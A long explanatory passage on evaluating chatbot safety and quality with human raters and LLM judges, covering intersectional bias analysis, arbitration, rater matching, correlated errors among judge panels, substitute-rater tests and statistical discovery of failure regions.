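Suppose a chatbot produces stereotypes in 30% of conversations about Black women or white men, and in 20% of conversations about Black men or white women. If each of the four groups has the same number of conversations, the rate is 25% for each race and each gender, so a developer who looked at race and gender separately would see no difference.

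Weidinger and colleagues looked for such patterns with two nested statistical models, meaning that the larger one contains everything in the smaller one plus some extra terms. In outline, the models were:

smaller model: rule violation = baseline + race + gender

larger model: rule violation = baseline + race + gender + (race × gender)

The larger model fitted significantly better for both hate speech (p = 0.004) and stereotypes (p = 0.016), although neither race nor gender alone showed a significant difference. In exploratory tests, the chatbot was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, but not others.

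Weidinger and colleagues attribute this pattern to the chatbot, but matching makes that hard to establish. Black women normally rated the conversations about Black women, and white men rated those about white men. On the DICES-350 panel, strictness varied with the combination of race and gender. If STAR's raters differed in the same way, a chatbot that treated every group equally badly would still appear to treat some worse. The dialect study had the same problem, and anchor items would help here too.

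Some groups also had very few raters. About 2% of the participants, roughly six people, were non-binary, so one or two strict raters could noticeably change that group's result. The researchers missed their recruitment targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. Adding age, religion or disability would require more raters as well as more conversations.

### When a third rater decides

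STAR's raters agreed more than the DICES-350 panel (an alpha of 0.50 versus about 0.17), perhaps because each conversation tested one stated rule. When a conversation's two ratings differed by two or more steps on the four-point scale, an arbitrator read the conversation and both raters' explanations, then gave a third rating with reasons. The researchers matched arbitrators by the same rules as raters and kept all three ratings.

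In one dispute, the chatbot had responded to a user's complaint about racism by adding that not all white women are racist. The arbitrator accepted one rater's point that it would have been better not to single out white women, and another's that nobody should be called racist because of their race or gender. But the arbitrator concluded that the chatbot had rejected the user's stereotype and so had not broken the rule. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both sides like this. They do not report how many conversations went to arbitration or how often it changed the result, so the study cannot show whether arbitration made the ratings more accurate.

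The two-step threshold also misses some disputes. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't break the rule" are opposite verdicts but only one step apart. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, uses a similar threshold but also monitors smaller differences for signs of systematic bias. Its two raters settle large disputes through discussion instead of calling in a third person.

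Arbitration can improve on a vote only if the explanations influence the arbitrator. Suppose each rater has a one-in-five chance of noticing a false claim, as with Med-PaLM 2's statement about skin thickness. At least one of two raters will notice it 36% of the time, and both will notice it 4% of the time. An arbitrator who ignores their explanations has the same one-in-five chance, so the final verdict will be right about 10% of the time, the same as with a majority vote of three. If a correct explanation always persuades the arbitrator, the figure rises to 36%.

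Arbitration has worked well on questions with definite answers. In *CLEV* (2025), a third LLM judge decided when two others disagreed about whether an answer was right. On one set of questions, this raised the judges' F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, from 72.9% to 86.6%. *Peerify* (2026) used a person to settle disputes between two language models over claims in peer reviews. In about one dispute in ten, the arbitrator rejected both models' answers and supplied a third.

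Disputes about hate speech often have no such answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on which raters disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and the average overlap between two raters' highlights was 0.586 when their labels differed and 0.568 when their labels matched. Raters who disagreed had evidently noticed much the same words but judged differently whether those words were hateful. An arbitrator in such a case mainly adds one more opinion.

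Some of STAR's disputes came from unclear instructions. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story that contained stereotypes also promoted them. They also disagreed about who was to blame when the chatbot followed the rule at first but broke it after the user pressed further. If arbitrators settle these questions one conversation at a time, the answer will depend on who arbitrates. It would be better to decide them once, rewrite the rule, and ask people to rate the conversations again. Any remaining gap between groups would be less likely to reflect different readings of the rule.

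Discussion can help find such problems. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), raters of language about autistic people often disagreed about how to separate "anti-autistic" from "ableist" speech, and so did the people who created the dataset. After discussing this as a group, the raters proposed simpler labels. STAR's arbitrators could read the two raters' reasons, but the raters could not answer each other or correct a misunderstanding.

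These methods are still less common than voting. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority vote, 27 that brought in additional raters and eight that held meetings.

### Whose judgment should count

One argument for prioritising affected people is that they know more about the harm. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, draw on standpoint theory, which holds that marginalised people can develop ways of recognising mistreatment that others lack. For example, calling someone a "strong Black woman" can sound like praise to someone who does not recognise the stereotype. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) describes a project in which community members recognised details of gang interactions that graduate students with social work training missed.

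Weidinger and colleagues also argue from legitimacy. They suggest that the people a remark targets should have priority in judging whether it is offensive, since they are the ones it affects. This argument does not require them to be more accurate than anyone else.

Both arguments are harder to apply when members of a group disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities judged posts containing slurs that some members of their own community have reclaimed. Alpha was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. The panels were small, but such low agreement makes it risky to have two matched raters represent a whole group, as STAR does.

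Affected people aren't always the stricter judges. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 136,000 labels to compare how members of a group and outsiders rated posts about that group. Their ratings differed for 16 of 29 demographic attributes, with members seeing more hate than outsiders for ten and less for six. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, while Asian raters gave higher ratings than outsiders to posts about Asians.

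Weidinger and colleagues present matching as a way to get more sensitive ratings, but these results show that it can also make ratings more lenient. A developer who gives affected people priority because of their knowledge or stake in the outcome should accept their judgment whether it is stricter or more lenient than other raters'. A developer who accepts it only when it is stricter is choosing whichever group objects more, and an any-vote rule would make that choice explicit.

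Matching also depends on choosing the right category. In *PluriHarms* (2026), the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings were experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media, and a survey of race and gender would miss both. Munir and colleagues asked heterosexual men about their lives before having them rate posts on gender and sexuality, and some of the men drew on their social class or where they had grown up. A group may also judge content differently even when the content is not about that group. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women's harm ratings of images still differed from men's after the researchers removed sexually explicit and gender-related images.

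Fazelpour and Fleisher partly anticipate this objection in their version of standpoint theory. They argue that people achieve a standpoint by reflecting on oppression and resisting it with others, so belonging to a group does not guarantee a standpoint, and outsiders can sometimes gain one. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to use, because a recruiter can't tell from a demographic form who has achieved a standpoint.

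The members of a group who become raters may also be unrepresentative of it. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Táíwò points out that people often reach influential positions because their lives differ from those of the people they are supposed to represent. Efforts to protect raters can also make them less representative. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 people who had faced prejudice for attending less prestigious South Korean universities tried to find the same prejudice in language models. The researchers sensibly excluded seven applicants with symptoms of trauma, but this may have removed some of the people whom the prejudice had hurt most. The participants used their experience to find biased replies and felt more agency, but they also reported stress and negative thoughts about their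 group.

Táíwò does not conclude that institutions should ignore affected people. In Flint, Michigan, residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad, while the state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe. The residents worked with scientists to collect and test samples, and found lead in the water. Developers can likewise test some of the objections that matched raters raise, such as the DIVE rater's complaint about Argentinians shown as poor. Comparing outputs about different groups would show whether the system treats them differently, but not whether the result is offensive.

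## LLM judges: whether models can replace missing raters

Even a large exercise can fail to recruit its intended raters, as STAR did with non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. LLM judges cost far less than human raters and can rate every output. Some developers run several judges on the same outputs and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Others use a model to predict how people missing from the panel would have rated an output.

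### How many opinions a panel of judges contains

A panel's disagreement can only reveal mistakes that its members don't all make. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine models from seven developers made the same mistakes. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

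For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes say nothing about the other's, and 1 if both go wrong on exactly the same items. The average, φ, was 0.391. The effective number of votes in a panel of k judges is then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

This panel therefore has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, and the result means that the average of these nine votes is about as unstable as the average of two independent ones. Larger panels barely help. Five of the judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would provide 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

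Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. By comparison, ten labels drawn at random from the hundred people's answers contained about 5.8 effective votes.

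The next table groups the 1,000 items by how the nine judges voted.

| Votes for each answer | Items | Panel's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 21% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 37% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 35% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 53% |
| Split among all three answers | 111 | 46% |

Disagreement among the judges is informative, since a close vote was far more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one. But unanimous verdicts were wrong on 29 of 319 items. Kohli estimates that a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases if the judges had erred independently.

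"Wrong" here means different from the most common human answer, and some of those answers were contested. All nine judges missed the most common human answer on 51 items, though not always with the same wrong answer. Of these, 36 were in the third of the data on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. In such cases, the judges' agreement hides a dispute among people more than a plain mistake. Overall, disagreement among judges correlated at only 0.30 with disagreement among people.

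Most of Kohli's data consist of sentence pairs like these, so a split vote shows that the panel's verdict is unreliable, not that a chatbot's output is bad. One test did use model outputs, with 1,000 pairs of replies in which one reply was known to be better. The judges' errors were even more correlated on that test, leaving the panel with 1.99 effective votes. The panel chose the better reply 92.7% of the time, less often than its best member (95.5%).

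### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Judges can also agree because they apply the same standard, which may not be the one people use. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,182 real model answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored each answer on three criteria. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

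| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (meets checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% as much as two people did. A developer who saw only the judges' scores might therefore wrongly conclude that the judges could replace a human panel. On task quality, which has more definite answers, the figure was 88%.

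Averaging several judges' scores helps up to a point. For linguistic acceptability, one judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores. The average of five judges reached about 0.38, and a third person reached 0.43. Mukherjee and colleagues project that an unlimited number of judges would reach about 0.40, so adding more judges of the same kind would not match the third person. For task quality, two judges were enough to do so.

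A judge can also agree with people on average quality yet miss many of the worst outputs. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, compared judges' scores for news summaries with scores from developers of summarisation systems. About 80% of the summaries that GPT-4 called incoherent were incoherent by the developers' standard, but it found just under half of all the incoherent ones, and about 28% of the summaries it passed were incoherent. Combining three strong models improved detection only slightly. Newer judges may do better than GPT-4, but a developer can find out how much they miss only by having people check some of the outputs they pass. Those people need to be competent at the task, since crowd workers found only 22% of the incoherent summaries.

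### Judges' thresholds change with the group a comment targets

Some shared leanings concern particular groups of people. *Rating the Raters* tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 5,990 social media comments aimed at 14 groups. The judges answered survey questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or dehumanising. The statistical model predicts the log-odds that a judge will choose one answer over the next milder one:

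log-odds = θ − δ − α − τ − β

θ is the comment's hatefulness, fixed at a value calculated from human ratings. δ allows for some survey questions needing a more extreme comment than others, and τ does the same for the steps between answers. α is the judge's general threshold for calling something hateful, and β is the change in that threshold when a comment targets a particular group. If β is zero for every group, the judge applies one threshold to all of them.

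Nine judges and 14 groups gave 126 values of β, 82 of which differed significantly from zero. With so many comments, even a small difference can be significant, so the count is better evidence that differences are common than that they are large. All nine judges had a lower threshold for comments targeting Muslims, meaning that they called these comments hateful more readily than the human scale predicted. Most had a higher threshold for comments targeting gay people. The more capable models generally had higher thresholds for comments targeting Black people, while the less capable ones generally had lower thresholds.

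Disagreement within a panel of judges could reveal some of these biases. The judges' thresholds moved in different directions for comments about Black people, so they should disagree on some of those comments. For comments about Muslims, the thresholds all moved in the same direction, so the judges could agree with one another and still all differ from the human ratings. A developer would notice this shared bias only by comparing the judges' ratings with human ones.

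The human scale may also be wrong. If the original raters tended to overlook hatred of Muslims, the LLM judges' lower threshold would partly correct that error. Ratings from Muslims would help settle this, and more LLM judges could not replace them. People also wrote the comments being rated, so the study shows how models judge hateful language in general, not how they judge chatbot replies.

### Items that are hard for judges and items that are hard for people

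A developer who uses LLM judges to choose which items people should read might hope that the judges and people find the same items difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 LLM judges on 1,600 news summaries. The raters scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance.

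Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the human scores and another to the judges' scores. Each model predicts a score from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion. They measured how far the actual scores fell from these predictions. If the model predicts that all raters will give a summary about 4 for relevance, but their scores range from 1 to 5, that item counts as hard. A bad summary isn't necessarily hard, because raters may all see that it is bad.

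The LLM judges' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37 with people's. The correlation was 0.28 for how hard each summary was, and 0.15 when difficulty was measured separately for each criterion. People disagreed with the predictions more on coherence, while the judges disagreed more on consistency. Counting an item as hard if its difficulty was above that group's own median, 75% of the consistency items were hard for the judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

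Some of the mismatch is probably noise, since eight people's scores give only a rough measure of how hard an item is, and random error pulls correlations towards zero. The judges were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. When Cong and colleagues kept only the larger judges and the three expert raters, judges and raters agreed much more about quality (rank correlation 0.69) but still hardly at all about which items were hard (0.09). All the data come from one collection of summaries, so the pattern may differ for other tasks.

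Judges' struggles with consistency, which anyone can check against the article, are compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that judges were closest to people on a checkable criterion. One study measures how much judges differ from one another, and the other measures how closely they match people. Small models may scatter on consistency because some of them lack the skill to check facts, while stronger models can still get it right. In the older study of the same summaries, GPT-4 found 71% of the inconsistent ones, a better result than it achieved for coherence. Judges' low scatter on coherence doesn't mean that they were right about it, because a mistake that every judge makes produces no scatter, and this method would class the item as easy.

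A developer who sends people only the items that divide the judges will therefore miss many that would divide people. Cong and colleagues propose sending people the items that are hard for judges but easy for people, because human ratings add most there. They tried to identify these items from features such as article length and the number of digits in the summary, but the method's AUROC was only 0.63 (0.5 is guessing), which is still too weak to rely on.

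### Predicting how a missing rater would have voted

Disagreement among LLM judges is weak evidence of what a particular group of people would think. An alternative is to train a model on people's individual ratings and information about who they are. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023), an early attempt at this, used a dataset in which five people rated how offensive each text was, from 0 to 4. The raters also described their backgrounds and answered a short survey about their experience online, including whether they had been the target of toxic comments.

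The system has two parts. One predicts a rater's score from the text and details about the rater, such as their age, race, politics and survey answers. The other uses only the text to identify the group it might harm. The system then looks for raters in that group and predicts their scores.

The table shows the average size of the prediction errors. The individual and average ratings are on the 0-to-4 scale, and the last column shows the error in predicting the variance of each text's ratings.

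| Information given to the model | One person's rating | Average rating of a text | Variance of a text's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Information about the rater clearly helped, as it did with the targeted groups' ratings, where the improvement was 22%. The survey answers were as useful as the demographics, which fits the evidence from *PluriHarms* that experience of online toxicity predicts harm ratings better than race or gender. A developer can therefore learn something about raters from survey answers without asking them to disclose, for instance, their sexual orientation.

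An error of 0.69 is still large compared with the average gap of 0.43 between Black and White raters in the DIVE image data, which used the same range of scores. Averaging predictions for many people would cancel some of the error, but not a mistake the model makes about the whole group.

The model can estimate a person's missing rating of a new text because it learned from similar people who had rated other texts. If a group had no raters in the training data, the model would have to rely on associations it picked up from general text, and these may be stereotypes. Nobody could measure the error either, because there would be no real ratings from that group to compare with the predictions.

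### A test for substitute raters

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, provide a way to check whether a model can stand in for a typical rater. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human ratings for each. It replaces one of the three with the model's rating, then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. In one round, the model does well enough if

(alpha with the model − alpha with people only) + 0.1 × (1 − alpha with people only) > 0

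The second term is the loss of agreement the researchers will accept, which is 10% of the existing disagreement. The model passes the test if the total is above zero in about 95% of the rounds. In one image dataset with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to DICES-350, the chatbot safety conversations. Of eleven models, each with its best prompt, four passed when the human ratings came from the whole panel: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and much smaller Gemma-3-12B. They then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, drawing all three human ratings from that group. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group, so matching the whole panel did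 not guarantee matching each group in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed there and in two other groups.

The failures were all narrow, and even a model with a 95% chance of passing each of the 13 tests would pass all of them only about half the time if the tests were independent. The three models were poor substitutes for Latinx raters, who also had the highest alpha of any group, 0.25, so a substitute had to be more consistent to match them. As with their high group association index, the cause may be that these raters made fewer random mistakes, not that they held a distinct view of safety.

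The passes are also weaker evidence than they look. Alpha for the whole panel was 0.20, so the allowed loss was 0.08 (0.1 × 0.8), or 40% of the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is very low. Eight of the 13 groups fell below 0.2, with White raters lowest at 0.14. The human pool also had 123 members, so it included the 19 whom the dataset's creators had dropped for poor work, which made passing easier because careless raters are easier to replace. None of the 13 groups combined race with gender, although that combination mattered most in earlier analyses of this panel.

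A model could even pass the test within a group while failing to flag the conversations that matter most to that group. Suppose every member of a group objects to the same three of 350 conversations, and a model rates all three safe but otherwise rates like a typical member. If about a third of all verdicts are "unsafe", the model's three mistakes would lower alpha by only about 0.01, within the allowed 0.08. The test also cannot detect errors the model shares with people. A model that missed Med-PaLM 2's false claim about skin thickness would have agreed with eight of the ten experts who read it.

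The pooled version of the test is especially unsuitable for finding unequal service. Omar and colleagues simulated panels in which a larger and a smaller group held different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel, because it disagreed with most raters. A developer who wants a substitute for an underrepresented group could therefore reject the best candidate by testing it against the whole panel.

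Testing within the group avoids this, but it requires members of the group. Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough, or 300 ratings per group at three ratings each. A developer could collect those, test a model on them, and, if it passes, use it to rate thousands of other outputs of the same kind. That could save a lot of money, but it would only extend ratings the group had already given. Passing also justifies replacing only one rater in three. Three copies of the model, or three models with correlated errors, would not provide the variety of a human panel.

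### Sorting outputs for people to read

LLM judges are better suited to deciding what people should read first than to making the final judgment. In Kohli's data, the judges split 5–4 or among all three answers on 227 items, and the panel's answer was wrong on 113 of them. A random 227 items would contain about 64 wrong answers, so a reviewer who started with the closest votes would find errors almost twice as fast. But finding 90% of the errors would require reading all 681 items with any disagreement, which saves only a third of the work. In the medical study of incomplete answers, sorting would have saved clinicians less than a tenth of the reading.

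Sorting is safe only if people also read a random sample of the items on which the judges agree. In Kohli's data, a sample of 100 unanimous items would contain about nine errors, from which the developer could estimate about 29 among all 319. The sample must be random, because a reviewer who picks suspicious items cannot estimate how many errors remain. It should also include outputs that every judge approved, since otherwise no one would read these before they reach users. Developers can also combine the same human ratings with the judges' scores to estimate overall quality from fewer human ratings.

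Reviewers of the sample need to be able to recognise the failure. If LLM judges approve a reply that misreads a letter written in Jamaican English, reviewers who don't know the dialect may approve it too. Some of the sample should therefore go to raters from groups the system might serve badly.

Judges may have missed errors even when people check a sample of agreed items and find none. If the sample has 100 items, the true error rate could still be about 3%. A failure that affects three outputs in a thousand has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in such a sample, even if it affects most requests from one small group of users.

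## From disputed outputs to a confirmed failure region

Suppose a city's transport authority runs a chatbot that plans trips and answers questions about tickets. The chatbot's average ratings are good, but the authority wants to know whether some kinds of question get worse answers and whether some passengers get worse service. It can afford 8,000 ratings. The example and its results are fictional, but the calculations apply to any assistant.

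### Rating a shared sample

The authority draws 400 requests at random from those received in one month. It recruits 60 people from each of four groups: wheelchair users, parents of small children, passengers over 70 and other regular passengers. Each reply gets ratings from three people in each group, so each person rates 20 replies. They judge only whether the reply would let the person who asked make the trip or buy the ticket.

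The authority scores each reply by entropy and by group gap, which here is the difference between one group's rejection rate and everyone else's. If all three wheelchair users reject a reply and nobody else does, its entropy is 0.81, the same as if the three objections came from three different groups. But its largest group gap is 100 percentage points, compared with 33 when the objections are spread across three groups. About one in 55 replies with three objections would show a gap that large by chance.

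Staff first read the replies with large group gaps, then those with high entropy and no clear gap, which often involve vague requests or differences of taste. They also read every reply that all four groups rejected and a random sample of those that nobody rejected, since neither score identifies them. They check the random sample against timetables and station records.

Suppose 250 replies drew no objection and 12 of them are wrong. A random sample of 60 will include at least one of the 12 about 97% of the time. In this example, the check finds a reply that tells a deaf passenger to phone a helpline. The panel had no deaf members, and nobody on it noticed the problem. This problem becomes a candidate for a separate test with deaf raters.

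### Finding regions by clustering

The next step is to find out what the bad replies have in common. Researchers call this slice discovery, where a slice is a set of inputs that share some property. One approach represents each input as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. Software then looks for clusters with many errors.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is an early example, built for classifiers of images and medical signals. First, a model trained on inputs paired with text turns each input into an embedding. A second model then groups the inputs by their embeddings, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions, so that a cluster tends to contain similar inputs with similar mistakes. Finally, the method compares each cluster with the embeddings of written phrases to describe it. Such a method might reveal that a detector of collapsed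 lungs fails on X-rays without a chest drain. Drains treat the condition, and some detectors had learned to detect them instead of the collapse.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a slice with poor results, often because they had made some kind of input rare in the training data or mislabelled part of it. Domino found 36% of the slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and it produced the slice's exact name in 35% of settings. Because it missed almost two-thirds of the slices, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a system has no weaknesses.

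A cluster also needs a correct description before anyone can test it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people the output of Domino and another method and asked them to hypothesize where an object detector was failing. The researchers checked 180 of these hypotheses by measuring the detector's accuracy on new images that matched each description. People formed correct hypotheses more often with the two methods than with a random set of errors. But a description that fitted most of the images in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer, and different people often described the same slice differently.

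The same could happen at the transport authority. If a cluster of bad replies mentions lifts, prams and the airport, one employee may conclude that the chatbot fails on questions about lifts, and another that it fails on trips to the airport. The authority should write down and test both hypotheses.

A person can also guide the clustering. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied errors in detecting toxic comments, some of which concerned particular demographic groups. Their software repeatedly selected examples for an annotator to label as belonging to a slice or not. On several slices, selecting the examples whose membership was least certain gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available membership labels. People had defined these slices beforehand, so the result shows that the method reduces labelling work, but not that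 it would find an unexpected failure.

### Finding regions with a tree

The other main approach divides the data by recorded features, such as the length of a request or the number of changes in a trip. In *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025) describe an algorithm that considers every feature and every possible cut-off, and makes the split with the highest value of

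s = (μ_L − μ_R)² / Var(μ_L − μ_R)

μ_L and μ_R are the system's average performance on the two sides of the split, and Var is the estimated variance of the difference between them. Dividing by it favours differences that are large compared with their uncertainty. The algorithm then splits each side in the same way, which produces a tree, and prunes branches that add too little.

The authority counts a reply as a failure if at least two of the three raters in any group rejected it. By this rule, 56 of the 400 replies failed. Two possible splits are:

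| Split | Failures on one side | Failures on the other | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a trip without stairs, or does not | 20 of 40 (50%) | 36 of 360 (10%) | 24.6 |
| Weekend or weekday | 17 of 100 (17%) | 39 of 300 (13%) | 0.9 |

The algorithm chooses the first, and the authority has a candidate region that it can describe in words: requests for step-free trips.

The 10% elsewhere may be mostly noise. If each rater has a one-in-ten chance of rejecting an adequate reply, at least two of the three raters in some group will reject it about 11% of the time. The rule is good enough for choosing what to test, but the authority shouldn't publish these numbers as failure rates.

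A tree describes its regions automatically, but only with features that somebody recorded. If nobody had recorded whether a trip must avoid stairs, the tree might have split on the word "lift" or missed the region. *EvalTree* (2025) avoids this problem by using a language model to describe the skill that each test item requires. EvalTree then clusters the descriptions into increasingly broad skills and scores the tested model on each. Older search tools also need numerical features such as age to be divided into bands first. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) uses these features directly, and it also separates systematic errors in one direction from errors that are only more variable.

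### Why confirmation needs fresh data

The 50% failure rate for step-free trips is probably an overestimate, because a search tends to pick regions where the model happened to do badly in the sample. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson recommend growing the tree on one part of the data and estimating performance in each region on another, since estimates from the data used to grow the tree are likely to be biased.

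Searching widely also produces regions that aren't real. If the authority tests 200 candidate regions at the 5% significance level and none of them is a real weakness, it should expect about ten false finds. Suppose instead that 10 of the 200 are real and the test detects 80% of real ones. The authority will then find 8 real regions and 9 or 10 false ones, and won't be able to tell them apart. Testing these finds again on new data would keep about 6 of the real regions and, on average, 0.5 of the false ones. Repeating the test on the old data would remove nothing, because the same chance patterns would still be there.

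Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show how much difference this makes in *Measurement Under Selection*. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. For each one, it compares the model's error rates on items with and without the property. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the items many times to see how large a difference chance can produce. If the real difference is larger than chance is likely to produce, JANUS tests the property on a second set of items, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

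The researchers first used JANUS on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in linked tables, and they designed some questions to need more lookups than others. The difference in error rates between questions with long and short chains of lookups was 67 points in the first half of the data and 48 in the second, so the effect was real but the first estimate exaggerated it.

The researchers then turned to samples from two public benchmarks. A search tool called SliceLine found groups of questions with error rates of 55% to 57% on one and 85% to 93% on the other, though the model's overall error rates were already 44% and 51%. JANUS confirmed none of the properties they had chosen to test. In a separate analysis, one property initially showed a difference of 36 points, but the difference was only 5 points on the second set of items.

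A failure to confirm is also weak evidence when the samples are small. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. Its confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points in two of the designs and 46 in the third. JANUS was also no better than the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the method used for the chatbot safety panel. When the researchers removed all real patterns from one benchmark's data, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. A developer can therefore use Benjamini–Hochberg, as long as the final test uses separate data.

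*SubROC* (2025) does much the same, searching one part of a dataset and testing the results on the rest with a stricter correction. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) warns that estimates for small groups at the ends of a tree can change from one split of the data to the next, and recommends checking whether the pattern remains without the smallest groups.

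### Writing new requests and recruiting new raters

For the transport chatbot, holding back some of the original ratings during the search would help avoid mistaking a chance pattern for a real weakness. New requests rated by new people provide a stronger test, because several of the original 60 wheelchair users may have recently been stranded at the same station, and that experience would affect their held-back ratings too.

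Before collecting any requests, the authority writes down the region, what counts as a failure, and how large a gap would matter. It then asks people who need step-free trips to write requests in their own words. About half are wheelchair users, and the rest are mostly parents with prams and travellers with heavy luggage. The writers don't see the failed replies, since they might copy them. Each writer gets a random pair of stations and a random time of day, much as STAR's red teamers got random instructions, so that the requests don't concentrate on one notoriously bad station.

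The authority also collects ordinary requests, including some for the same trips without the step-free requirement. If the chatbot fails on those trips too, the problem may be the stations or the timetable, and the description of the region is wrong.

New raters judge the replies. Wheelchair users rate replies to wheelchair users, and the other travellers rate replies to people like themselves. Both groups also rate the same few anchor items, which show how much of any gap between their ratings comes from one group being stricter. A pilot with a few dozen replies can reveal unclear instructions, which are better fixed then than left to arbitration. Staff check the proposed routes against the record of working lifts, because agreement among raters doesn't establish that a lift works.

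### Many items or many raters per item

A fixed number of ratings can cover many replies once each or a few replies many times. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to compare these choices in *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. They asked how many ratings it takes to show reliably that one model matches human ratings better than another, and did not look for failure regions.

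The researchers fitted a statistical model to real datasets, including the DICES-350 safety ratings and the D3 ratings of offensiveness, and used it to simulate human ratings. Model A answered with the same probabilities as people. Model B's probabilities were a mixture of people's and random noise, with 30% noise in the main results. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and from 1 to 500 raters per item, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

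The best number of raters per item depended mostly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches people's most common answer. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's responses call a comment toxic, the item counts as a match under accuracy, but total variation includes the 30-point difference. The table gives the smallest budget at which the difference between the models was significant, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

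| Ratings simulated | Accuracy: budget / raters per item | Total variation: budget / raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 / 1 | 1,000 / 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES-350) | 1,000 / 1 | 500 / 80 |
| Offensiveness (D3) | 2,500 / 2 | 1,000 / 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 / 1 | 250 / 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 / 100 | 250 / 240 |

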